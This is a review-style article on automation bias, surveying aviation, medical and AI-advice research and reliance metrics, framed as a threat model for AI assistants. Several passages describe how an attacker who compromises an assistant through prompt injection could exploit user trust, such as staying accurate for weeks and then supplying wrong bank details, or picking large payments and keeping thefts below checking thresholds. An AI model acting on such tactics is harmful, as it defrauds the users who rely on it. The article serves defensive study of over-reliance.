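# Automation bias as an attack surface for AI assistants

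## What is automation bias, and what causes it?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough. *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article in the patient-safety magazine PSQH, describes a typical case. A hospital patient was due 300 mg of Dilantin, an anti-seizure drug, but the screen on the ward's automated dispensing cabinet showed diltiazem, which lowers blood pressure and slows the heart. The nurse saw that the screen did not match the patient's medication record, assumed the screen was right, and gave the patient diltiazem. Staff found the mistake the next morning, when the patient had low blood pressure and a slow pulse.

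Nobody meant this patient harm. Someone who controlled the screen, though, could have counted on the same reaction.

### The terms

Automation bias means giving too much weight to an automated system's output and too little to contrary evidence or one's own checking. It leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is doing something wrong because the system advised it, as the nurse did. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a writer leaves in a wrong word that the spelling checker did not flag.

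Complacency, a related term, means watching an automated system less closely than one should, usually because it has worked well so far. Researchers disagree on whether it is separate from automation bias. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies of AI tools, uses the two terms interchangeably, but some researchers it cites argue that complacency and automation bias arise in different situations.

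Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and one can occur without the other. Romeo and Conti use the definition of trust from John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 review, in which a person trusts an automated system if they expect it to help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is what the person then does with the output. Over-reliance means accepting an assistant's output when it is wrong, while under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. A dislike of machine advice that leads to under-reliance is called algorithm aversion. Trust calibration is how closely people's trust in a system matches its reliability. Harmful compliance is following advice, or approving an action, that damages the user or others. Verification cost, the time and effort needed to check whether an output is right, is an important factor.

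A language-model assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers requests in ordinary language using a model trained on a very large body of text. An agent is an AI system that acts through tools, such as running code or sending email. Both read material that strangers wrote, such as web pages and incoming email, which makes prompt injection possible. In prompt injection, instructions planted in such material divert the assistant from the user's request. A compromised assistant is one whose inputs, memory, tools or instructions serve someone other than its user. A system's attack surface is the set of places where an outsider can enter or influence it.

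If users make predictable mistakes, they are part of the attack surface. An attacker who has gained some control over an assistant often still needs the user to do something, such as believe a false claim or allow a payment. A stranger's email would have to persuade the user to do this, but the user's own assistant mostly wouldn't, because the user already expects it to be right and is in the habit of acting on what it says. Predictable mistakes also let the attacker plan. Accidental faults occur more or less at random, and many don't matter, but an attacker can leave an assistant accurate for weeks and then make it give the wrong bank details once. Making the assistant leave out a warning the user needs can sometimes work just as well.

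### The cockpit experiments

Research on automation bias began in aviation. By the 1990s many airliners had "glass cockpits", in which computers and screens did much of the monitoring that pilots used to do from dials. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka worked with NASA's Ames Research Center to find out whether the computers were removing human error or creating new kinds of it.

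*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reported on glass-cockpit pilots who flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes one such failure on a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The warning system announced an engine fire that did not exist. Five other indicators would have shown a real fire, and the experimenters had reminded the pilots of them beforehand. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

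So the pilots knew the rule but didn't apply it. Mosier and colleagues also found that when pilots described how they had decided, they tended to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. In an incident investigation, a user's sincere account of having checked is therefore weak evidence that they did.

Later summaries give different error rates. Goddard's doctoral thesis on automation bias in medicine lists a commission error rate of 0% for a 1997 aviation study by Mosier's group, whereas a 2010 review by the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey gives 100% for the false engine fire. The higher figure fits the account in Aviation Today. If both figures refer to the same pilots, the 0% is probably a mistake.

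The pilot study had no comparison group flying without the automation, so it could not show that the computer caused the errors. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick included one in a 1999 study. Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, the final report to NASA. Eighty students sat one at a time at a simplified flight simulator. Their most demanding task was to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick. They also had to press one button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and another whenever a gauge moved into its red zone. There were 100 of these events across eight trials, each a little over eight minutes long. Half the students had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to press, while the other half had only the map and the gauges.

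The aid gave no alert for six events, and for six others it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters told the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the instruments never would. A student who understood this should have followed the instruments whenever they differed from the aid. Skitka's report gives the following averages per student.

| Measure | With the aid | Instruments only |
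|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong directives followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | not applicable |
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Only one student with the aid followed none of the wrong directives, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

The last two rows show that the aid made people more accurate overall. Subtracting one row from the other leaves the twelve events on which the aid failed. Students with the aid got about 5.6 of these right, and students without it got about 11.8. The aid thus raised accuracy by some 13 percentage points on ordinary events and lowered it by some 52 on events where it failed. If those rates held steady, the aid would improve overall accuracy as long as it failed on fewer than about one event in five. This is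 a good argument for using the aid when its failures are accidental, but a poor one when an attacker picks the events. A user who judges an assistant by its overall record can therefore make a sensible choice and still be exposed to attack.

The participants were undergraduates earning course credit, and no aircraft depended on them, so it would be wrong to apply the 41% and 65% figures to pilots or doctors. The difference between the groups is more reliable because both faced the same events.

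In a second experiment, Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students, 48 of them working alone and the rest in pairs. One group received the usual instructions, which said they could check the aid's directives against the instruments. Another was told they had to check, and a third was taught about commission and omission errors and how to avoid them. Half of all the students also saw the word "Verify" with every directive. Having a partner, seeing the word "Verify" and being ordered to check made no difference to the number of errors. Only the lesson helped. Students who had it made fewer commission errors, following an average of 2.59 of six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 for those given the usual instructions, but they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else.

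### Why people go along

The simplest explanation is that checking takes effort. "People like to take short cuts," Skitka told Aviation Today, and a directive on a screen is much quicker to read than a set of gauges. Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi found direct evidence in prescribing, using viewing times to measure how thoroughly people checked the safety of the prescriptions they wrote. People checked less when decision-support software was available, and when the software was wrong, less checking was associated with more prescribing errors. If effort is the main cause, making verification easier should help more than telling people to be careful. The failure of Skitka's "must verify" instruction is consistent with this.

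The nurse had already seen both the screen and the record, so saving effort does not explain what the nurse did. A likelier cause is a belief that the machine's answer is better than one's own. Aviation Today describes the computer as a kind of authority figure that people take to be smarter than they are. In a milder form of this belief, a pilot who has not been following events closely may doubt their own grasp of the situation before doubting the software. Skitka accordingly distinguishes commission errors in which people act before looking for other information from those in which they notice the information and discount it.

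The 1999 data provide some support for this. Students who believed that the aid made them more accurate followed more of its wrong directives, with a correlation of 0.59. But students followed wrong directives even though, on average, they underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% when it was really 94%. They also all correctly recalled that the instruments were accurate. Knowing that an assistant makes mistakes therefore doesn't make a user much safer.

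In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey explained automation bias and complacency mainly in terms of attention. A person with several tasks has limited attention, so when a machine handles one of them, the person shifts attention to the others, which is usually sensible. If nothing goes wrong, the person learns that a quick look was enough and looks even less next time, which psychologists call learned carelessness. When the machine does fail, the person either doesn't look at the contrary evidence or looks at it without taking it in. The result is an omission error if the machine was silent, and a commission error if it gave wrong advice. On this account, complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of the same mechanism. Its strength depends on the person and the system, but Parasuraman and Manzey found it in experts as well as novices.

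This account explains why the problem grows with time and why good intentions don't cure it, but it fits some findings less well. In Skitka's experiment, the students with the aid did no better at the joystick task than the students without it, so any attention they shifted to that task didn't visibly improve their performance. Romeo and Conti also cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in people who had only one task to do. The bias seemed to depend on mental load, which can come from competing tasks but also from other sources, such as how complicated the output is to verify.

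Feeling less responsible may also contribute to automation bias. People put in less effort in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing, and they feel less answerable for a job they share. Skitka suggests that a computer can count as a member of the group. In the 1999 experiment, agreement that the aid allowed one to off-load responsibility correlated more strongly with commission errors (0.66) than anything else on the questionnaire. However, the analysis covered only 39 people, and they filled in the questionnaire after the flights, so some may have noticed how much they had relied on the aid and answered accordingly.

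Automation bias also depends on the machine's track record. People often make the fewest mistakes overall with the most reliable system, but they are worse at catching its rare failures. Goddard reports that complacency rises when a system is highly but not perfectly reliable, and that lower reliability can improve performance because people stay alert. One of the studies in the thesis puts the limit at around 70% reliability, below which the aid worsens performance or people stop using it. Trust also falls faster than it builds, and Romeo and Conti note that failures, particularly the first, can damage it badly.

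Lee and See's theory describes how such a record turns into reliance. In their view, trust guides reliance but doesn't determine it, since a hurried person may rely on a system they don't much trust. People base their trust on a system's performance (how well it has done), its process (how it works) and its purpose (what its designers meant it to do, and for whom). Besides being well calibrated, trust should have what Lee and See call resolution, meaning that it rises and falls with real differences in what the system can do, and specificity, meaning that it attaches to particular functions and moments and not just to the system as a whole.

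These distinctions apply rather well to a compromised assistant, though they were not made with attackers in mind. Suppose an assistant is right 98% of the time and its user trusts it to exactly that degree, so the user's trust is perfectly calibrated. Then the assistant reads a planted instruction and works for the attacker for the next ten minutes. Its purpose has changed, but the performance record the user relies on looks the same. The user would need to set their trust for those ten minutes specifically, and may have nothing to base it on.

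### What makes the bias stronger or weaker

Medicine has the largest body of evidence outside aviation, mostly on clinical decision support, which is software that advises on diagnosis or treatment. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed this evidence together with work from other fields. According to Goddard's thesis, which describes the search, 74 of 13,821 papers qualified, including 30 from healthcare and 26 from aviation. Most of the 74 found that people did better with decision support than without it.

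Four of the healthcare studies were similar enough to pool. In three, doctors read electrocardiograms with or without a computer's written interpretation. In the fourth, nurses checked handwritten or computer-generated drug infusion orders for errors. When the computer was wrong, people who had it made the corresponding error in 231 of 427 cases (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) for people without it. Wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by about a quarter (risk ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44).

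That effect is much smaller than Skitka's, partly because the control groups differed. Without automated help, Skitka's students almost never missed the critical events, while the doctors and nurses found these cases hard and often got them wrong. Counting every time people "followed" wrong advice would have given a figure of 54%, which would have included many mistakes they would have made anyway. Goddard regards a "negative consultation", in which a person switches from the right answer to the wrong one after seeing the advice, as the clearest measure.

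Some of the studies found no automation bias, even though it could have occurred. In one, the software raised false alarms over things that people would not have mistaken for a target, and participants easily dismissed them. Errors that resemble the user's own mistakes are presumably harder to catch, and an attacker who understands the task can try to induce errors of that kind.

Romeo and Conti summarise the review by Goddard and colleagues as finding that workload, task complexity and time pressure increase reliance on automation, and that confidence in one's own decision reduces it.

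The evidence on experience is mixed. According to PSQH, experienced staff rely less on technology as they become more confident in their own decisions, but familiarity with the technology can also make them less vigilant and lead them to doubt their instincts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the experiment with the clearest numbers, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, twelve were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced readers it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience helped, but the most experienced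 group still got more than half of these cases wrong. No real AI produced the suggestions, so the figures don't measure how often radiologists err with actual products. The experiment does show that a short run of correct answers followed by chosen errors can mislead specialists, and a patient attacker would use much the same method.

Mosier and colleagues varied how far they held the pilots in their study accountable, which had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation checked more and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may make people more careful, or careful people may be more likely to feel accountable. Either way, an organisation can't create that feeling simply by announcing that someone is responsible.

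Training has also had limited success. Skitka's lesson reduced commission errors, but Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from the wider literature that training and instructions do not prevent the bias. Alberdi (2009), a paper on decision support and alerting systems, offers a reason. Several different mechanisms can produce the behaviour called "over-reliance", though the term suggests one fault with one cure, and training or new procedures address only some of them. For example, a person who never looked at the gauges makes the same mistake as a person who looked but deferred to the screen, yet the two need different help.

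### How far this carries over to AI tools

Most of the systems in these experiments were simple alarms and advisory programs, and people may not treat modern AI the same way. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, says that automation bias has already caused harm involving AI and autonomous systems, with examples ranging from false legal accusations to deaths. The most authoritative assessment is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), which was reviewed by an advisory panel with members from more than 30 countries and international organisations.

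The report concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools. It treats omission and commission errors as established for older automation in aviation and monitoring tasks. For AI, it finds evidence of the bias in highly automated tasks and in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, with evidence on generative AI accumulating since January 2025. In one such experiment, a chatbot that helped people write also shifted their opinions toward its own suggestions. The report gives no single figure for the size of the effect, which appears to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability.

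The best test that Bengio and colleagues describe is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions attributed to an AI system, some of which were wrong. People were less likely to correct the wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. Both results match causes that Skitka proposed for automation bias in the cockpit, which suggests that the older research still applies. Even language models show something similar when they read the output of other software. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, found that models auditing computer code questioned a code analyser's false alarms far more often than its false assurances.

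The International AI Safety Report is cautious about remedies. It mentions making people more accountable, keeping them mentally engaged, teaching them how AI tools work, and "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether its staff over-rely on AI. Their effectiveness depends heavily on the setting. People often hand work to an AI system because it is convenient, so a measure that makes them do the work again removes the reason for using it. The report also finds large gaps in the evidence. Independent researchers have little access to records of how people use real assistants, and few studies have followed users for long enough to see how an assistant's good track record affects their checking.

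## How is harmful reliance on an assistant measured?

Researchers have no single measure of harmful reliance, and the choice of measure can change the conclusion. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should. Thirteen reported an over-reliance rate and eight an under-reliance rate. Ten used a pair of measures that count only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed.

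### Counting what people accept

An invented example shows how the measures differ. A user answers 100 yes-or-no questions, sees an assistant's answer to each, and may then change their own. The assistant is right on 80 questions, and the user's first answers are right on 75. They disagree on 35 questions, with the assistant right on 20 and the user right on 15. The user switches to the assistant's answer on 15 of the 20 questions where the assistant is right, which helps, and on 6 of the 15 where it is wrong, which does harm. The formulas below for agreement, switching and the two "relative" measures follow *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023).

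| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | final answers that match the advice ÷ all answers | 86/100 = 86% |
| Switch rate | switches to the advice ÷ initial disagreements | 21/35 = 60% |
| Over-reliance rate | wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice | 11/20 = 55% |
| Under-reliance rate | right advice rejected ÷ all right advice | 5/80 = 6% |
| Relative AI reliance | switches to right advice ÷ cases where only the AI was right at first | 15/20 = 75% |
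| Relative self-reliance | right first answers kept ÷ cases where only the person was right at first | 9/15 = 60% |
| Final accuracy | right final answers ÷ all answers | 84/100 = 84% |

The agreement and switch rates measure how much people rely on advice, but not whether they should. The same is true of the approval rate, which is the share of an agent's proposed actions that users allow. An approval rate of 95% could be sensible if nearly all the actions were harmless.

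The over-reliance rate of 55% includes five questions on which the user and the assistant independently made the same mistake, so the advice didn't change the user's answer. Relative self-reliance excludes these questions and considers only the 15 that the user first answered correctly. The advice led the user to change 6 of those answers (40%) to wrong ones, which Goddard calls negative consultations. But excluding shared mistakes can miss some harm, because an assistant that confirms a wrong answer may stop the user from looking again.

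To calculate the relative measures directly, researchers need to know what people thought before they saw the advice, so participants in 20 of the 22 experiments answered first and could revise afterwards. Answering first is a form of cognitive forcing, where an interface makes people think before they accept advice. These experiments may therefore understate over-reliance among people who ask an assistant before forming a view. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices. The measures suit advice that people either accept or reject, but a user may keep half of an assistant's draft and rewrite the rest.

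For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

One measure of reliance is how far people move from their first guess toward the advice they receive. Someone who first guesses 100, receives advice of 160 and settles on 145 has moved 45 of the 60 points, a weight of 0.75. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. People sometimes move away from the advice, which gives a weight below 0, or overshoot it, which gives a weight above 1. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) set these weights to 0 and 1 respectively in *Algorithm appreciation*. The measure is undefined when the first guess equals the advice, and erratic when the two are close.

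Weight of advice doesn't measure whether moving toward the advice made the estimate more accurate. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes the same limit for the switch rate. The person in the example has cut their error from 55 to 10 if the true figure is 155, but raised it from 10 to 55 if the true figure is 90.

### Telling good advice from bad

A user can reject wrong advice because they recognise it as wrong or because they reject most advice. Signal detection theory, a framework for studying how people tell signal from noise, separates these two reasons. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using it to study how well people oversee AI.

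In the version that Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) use in *Beyond AI advice*, the hit rate (HR) is how often people take the AI's answer when it disagrees with theirs and is right. The false alarm rate (FAR) is how often they take it when it disagrees and is wrong. Two numbers follow from these:

d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

c = −½ × [z(HR) + z(FAR)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of zero means the person can't tell right advice from wrong at all. A positive c means the person tends to refuse advice in general, and a negative c means they tend to accept it.

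The user in the example has a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 40%, which gives a d′ of 0.93 and a c of −0.21. Suppose a warning message halves the false alarm rate to 20%, but only by making the user more suspicious. Then d′ stays at 0.93, the hit rate falls to 53%, and final accuracy slips from 84% to about 83%. A study that reported only over-reliance would show an improvement and miss the lost accuracy. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that people can also be equally accurate with two AI systems and still make different kinds of error, which accuracy alone would not show.

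Berger and colleagues applied these formulas to ten datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they took its answer 34% of the time when the AI was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. These pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. So people were poor at telling right advice from wrong, and they rejected too much of it, given that the AI was right in 77% of cases. For four of the datasets, the researchers had to infer the rates by comparing people who received advice with others who did not.

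A single rate can also hide the direction of an error. Liu and Gao compared false notes about computer code with true notes about the same operations. Across seven language models, false assurances that the code was safe moved the verdict towards the note's claim by 0.16 more, on a scale from 0 to 1, than false alarms did. If people behave the same way, an average over both directions would understate the danger of false assurances.

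Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*: the usual measures judge people by whether they accept advice exactly when it is right, which requires hindsight. They propose comparing people with an ideal user who has the same information, knows how reliable each source is, and makes the best choice on that basis.

Their method can be applied to the 100 questions. Always following the assistant would give 80 right answers, which is the baseline. If the questions contained enough information to settle every disagreement, an ideal user would get 95 right, missing only the five that both the user and the assistant got wrong. That user would accept the assistant's answer in 20 of the 35 disagreements. The actual user accepted it in 21 but got only 84 right. An ideal user who had to accept 21 would have got 94. Of the 15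 right answers that an ideal user gains over the baseline, the actual user therefore lost one by relying on the assistant slightly too much, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, and ten by relying on it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss.

Guo and colleagues then reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help, and in which the original researchers had suspected over-reliance. People did rely on the AI more than was ideal, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from failing to tell which of the AI's answers were better than their own, so persuading these participants to trust the AI less would hardly have helped. The benchmark depends on estimating what an ideal user could have known, which is hard when every question is different. The main estimate in the reanalysis treats every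 answer as knowable, but a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions.

### Reported trust and observed behaviour

Asking people how much they trust a system is easier than watching what they do, and 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review included questions about people's impressions. Raees and Papangelis argue that these answers don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately. People may report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them, and they can underrate a system and still follow it, as the students in Skitka's experiment did.

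Users' reported trust still helps to predict their reliance on an assistant, but it is a poor substitute for observing that reliance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that users' trust at the start of an interaction affected how they relied on the AI, and that very high and very low trust both led to worse decisions.

The difference between trusting an answer and acting on it matters in security research. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) asked 205 people to rate, on a seven-point scale, their trust in AI answers that came with explanations. When people said the explanation was the reason for their rating, wrong answers averaged 4.53 and right ones 4.59. That small gap is worrying, but nobody had to act on an answer, so the study doesn't show how many people would have complied.

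### Separating the AI from the advice

People also follow bad advice from other people. The source effect is the difference that the AI makes:

source effect = compliance with wrong advice from an AI − compliance with identical advice from another source

Suppose three groups of 100 people face the same decision. Without advice, 35 make a certain mistake. When a colleague advises them to make it, 52 do, and when an AI gives the same advice, 60 do. The AI's bad advice raised the error rate by 25 percentage points, but the source effect, which is the difference between the AI and colleague groups, is only 8 points. A study without the colleague group would find the 25-point increase but couldn't measure the source effect. The medical studies that Goddard pooled had no colleague group.

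The 25-point figure shows how much damage a compromised assistant could do, and the 8-point figure helps to show whether an attacker gains more by corrupting an assistant than by impersonating a colleague.

Logg and colleagues isolated the effect of the advice's stated source. They asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph and then gave everyone the same advice, 163 pounds. They told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. The average weight of advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for the people. Only the description differed, so the gap of 0.15 is due to the stated source. However, the true weight was 164 pounds, so the experiment shows that the algorithm label made people follow good advice more closely, but not whether it would have made bad advice more harmful.

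### When checking pays

Failing to check is not always a mistake. Let q be the probability that the advice is wrong, d the probability that a check catches the error, L the loss from an error that gets through, and c the cost of a check. Checking pays when

q × d × L > c

Suppose a check catches 80% of errors (d = 0.8), an uncaught error causes a loss of 1,000 (L = 1,000), and the effort of checking is equivalent to a loss of 5 (c = 5). If the assistant is wrong 2% of the time (q = 0.02), a check prevents an expected loss of 16, so checking is worthwhile. If it is wrong 0.2% of the time (q = 0.002), a check prevents an expected loss of only 1.6, so checking is not worthwhile. The break-even error rate is 0.625%, or one in 160. Below that rate, a user who accepts everything is making the best choice despite an over-reliance rate of 100%, so a high over-reliance rate does not prove bias.

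People respond to these tradeoffs, at least to some extent. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies in which people worked through mazes with a simulated AI. When people were paid more for correct answers, they accepted fewer wrong ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is a strategic choice and not an unavoidable feature of human thinking. The cockpit results fit this conclusion less easily, because Skitka's students only needed to glance at the gauges.

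The person who checks often bears only part of the loss from an error. If an error costs an employer 1,000 but the employee only 200, then at an error rate of 2% a check is worth 16 to the employer and 3.2 to the employee, who will skip it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict formally. The workers in the model are unbiased and have correct beliefs, but some still delegate too much and check too little from the employer's point of view. A slight difference in how well someone detects errors can make them switch from doing a task themselves to handing it over entirely.

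More accurate AI makes the problem worse. In the example, cutting the error rate from 0.2% to 0.02% raises the loss at which checking becomes worthwhile from 3,125 to 31,250. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes a similar finding by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, that the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) shows that advice can worsen decisions even for a user who weighs accuracy against effort perfectly, because the user investigates less.

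Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, extended the rule to how long people should check. In his example, finding an existing error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it loses ten hours. Checking is then worthwhile only when the AI's error rate is above about 0.85%. Above that level, a worker who knows the AI's error rate spends less time checking a better AI, so the work gets faster but just as many errors get through. If the true error rate is above 8.5%, a worker who thinks the AI errs a tenth as often as it does appears to save about 12 minutes per task, but has a net loss of 33.5 minutes once the extra errors are counted.

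Checking too much is also a mistake. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) tested language models on a benchmark that penalizes each check. In one scenario, six of seven models chose a test that carried a penalty of 0.30 but reduced their expected loss by only 0.046.

### Errors that an attacker chooses

All these calculations use an average error rate. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a "blind" user, who knows how good a system is on average but not how large its error will be on the task at hand. This user's best choice is to adopt the system if its average quality is high enough. That reasoning works if the user's tasks are a fair sample of the tasks used to measure the average, but an attacker makes sure that they are not.

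Suppose an assistant prepares 1,000 payments with an average value of 1,000 and gets two of them wrong. If the errors are accidental, the expected loss is 2,000. Checking every payment would cost 5,000 and save 1,600, so the user is right not to check. If an attacker instead causes the two errors and picks payments of 50,000 each, the loss is 100,000, and checking every payment would have saved 80,000 of it. The assistant is still 99.8% accurate, and the user's trust still matches that accuracy exactly.

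A careful user could apply the rule to each payment separately. At an error rate of 0.2%, checking is worthwhile for any payment above 3,125, which would include both of the large ones. This defends against large thefts, but the attacker can keep each theft below that amount. The defence also requires the user to see what is at stake, and unlike a payment, a line of code or a missing warning usually has no visible value.

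The attacker can also influence the chance of detection. If the false payment details look so ordinary that a check catches only 4% of them, checking all 1,000 payments saves 4,000 of the 100,000 and costs 5,000. Checking this way would then lose money, and the user would need a different check, such as confirming the details with the recipient.

A long trial period can't rule out a later attack. Lijo calculates that, in his example, a user needs to check 352 drafts without finding an error to be 95% confident that checking is no longer worthwhile. The calculation assumes that later drafts resemble the earlier ones. If an attacker leaves the first 352 drafts alone, or gains control only afterwards, those checks provide no evidence about the drafts the attacker changes.

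The same assumption affects the rational benchmark. Guo and colleagues' ideal user is optimal for the experiment's mix of cases, so someone who matched that user perfectly could still do very badly if an attacker changed the mix. Measuring harmful compliance under attack therefore requires test cases with errors where an attacker would put them, and results reported separately for those cases.

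## Does advice gain credibility because an AI gives it?

Advice sometimes gains credibility when people think an AI gave it, but the label alone usually has a small effect, and in some settings it makes people less willing to accept the advice. Long, fluent explanations and a record without visible mistakes, which tend to come with an AI, seem to matter more. An attacker who corrupts someone's assistant gets these advantages as well as the label, which is all an attacker gets by passing off a message as an AI's.

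### Aversion and appreciation

Two influential sets of experiments appear to contradict each other. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five studies in which people made forecasts, such as how well business-school students had done. Participants then chose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a person's would decide their bonus. That person was the participant in four studies and someone else in the fifth. Before choosing, each participant saw how the model's forecasts had turned out, how the person's had, both, or neither.

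The model forecast better than people in every study. People's average error was 15–29% larger than the model's in predicting students' success and 90–97% larger in ranking US states by number of airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Four of the studies allow a comparison between people who had seen both forecasters and people who hadn't seen the model. Their published test statistics convert to phi values of 0.38, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.23, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. The effect is small to moderate, but it appeared even though 83% of the people who saw both forecasters had seen the model do better. Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in the model in all four studies, while seeing the person's larger errors clearly lowered confidence in the person in only one.

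Logg and colleagues found the opposite, which they called algorithm appreciation. In their weight-guessing experiment, people gave more weight to advice labeled as coming from an algorithm (d = 0.42, where d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations). The result held when people predicted songs' chart positions (a weight of advice of 0.37 for the algorithm and 0.21 for other people) and when they guessed how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 and 0.26). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to prefer the human advice.

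The two findings are compatible, because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Dietvorst's control groups had no information about past performance either, and they preferred the model or had no clear preference. When Logg and colleagues repeated this part of the airline task, 88% of people chose the model over another participant, and 66% chose it over themselves. So people seem to trust an algorithm until they see it fail, and then quickly lose that trust. They also rate their own judgement more highly than a stranger's, which can look like a dislike of algorithms when they are choosing between an algorithm and themselves.

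People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still rely on it too little. In another of Logg's experiments, some people learned that their advice came from an algorithm that drew on 314 people's estimates, and others that it came from one randomly chosen person. The best policy was to adopt the algorithm's estimate outright but move only halfway toward the single person's. People moved 34% of the way toward the algorithm's estimate and 24% of the way toward the person's.

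By contrast, 70 experts who worked in US national security gave little weight to advice from either source, and they forecast less accurately than ordinary participants who had the algorithm's advice. Discounting the advice would presumably have protected them if it had been bad.

### What the meta-analyses found

In the meta-analysis *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) combined 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people prefer AI to humans when the AI seems more capable than a person and the decision doesn't seem to need personal treatment. When both conditions held, people preferred AI by d = 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). Otherwise they preferred humans, with d = −0.50 (−0.63 to −0.37). This means a randomly chosen response to the AI would be more favourable than a randomly chosen response to the human about 58%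 of the time in the first case and 36% in the second.

MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), a press release about the study, illustrates the rule with examples from medicine and finance. Patients often prefer a human doctor to a more accurate AI for identifying skin cancer, because they feel the decision requires someone to understand their circumstances. But people readily turn to AI to forecast stock trends.

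The results behind these averages vary widely between studies. According to the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, even when both conditions for preferring AI held, 80% of new studies should find effects between −0.14 and 0.67, with outliers removed. A study could therefore meet both conditions and still find that people preferred the human. The included papers date from 2022 or earlier, before most people had used a language-model assistant, and cover subjects as different as news articles, job interviews and restaurant robots.

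Qin and colleagues also found that appreciation of AI was stronger in people's attitudes than in their behaviour. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a separate meta-analysis that may explain why. The meta-analysis distinguished bystanders, who judge advice without having to act on it, from decision-makers, who must accept or reject it. Bystanders had no significant preference between human and AI content, but decision-makers generally preferred human advice. The preference weakened when the decision felt remote, for example because it had little personal relevance. A person might therefore rate an AI's health plan as highly as a doctor's and still want the doctor's when their own health depends on it.

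Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, found a smaller overall preference for humans (d = −0.15) across 287 effects and 119,358 people. The averages for attitudes (−0.12) and behaviour (−0.17) did not differ significantly. But after adjusting for other differences between the studies, acceptance of AI was 0.27 standard deviations lower when researchers measured behaviour. People also accepted AI less when it acted for them than when it only gave advice, and acceptance rose over time.

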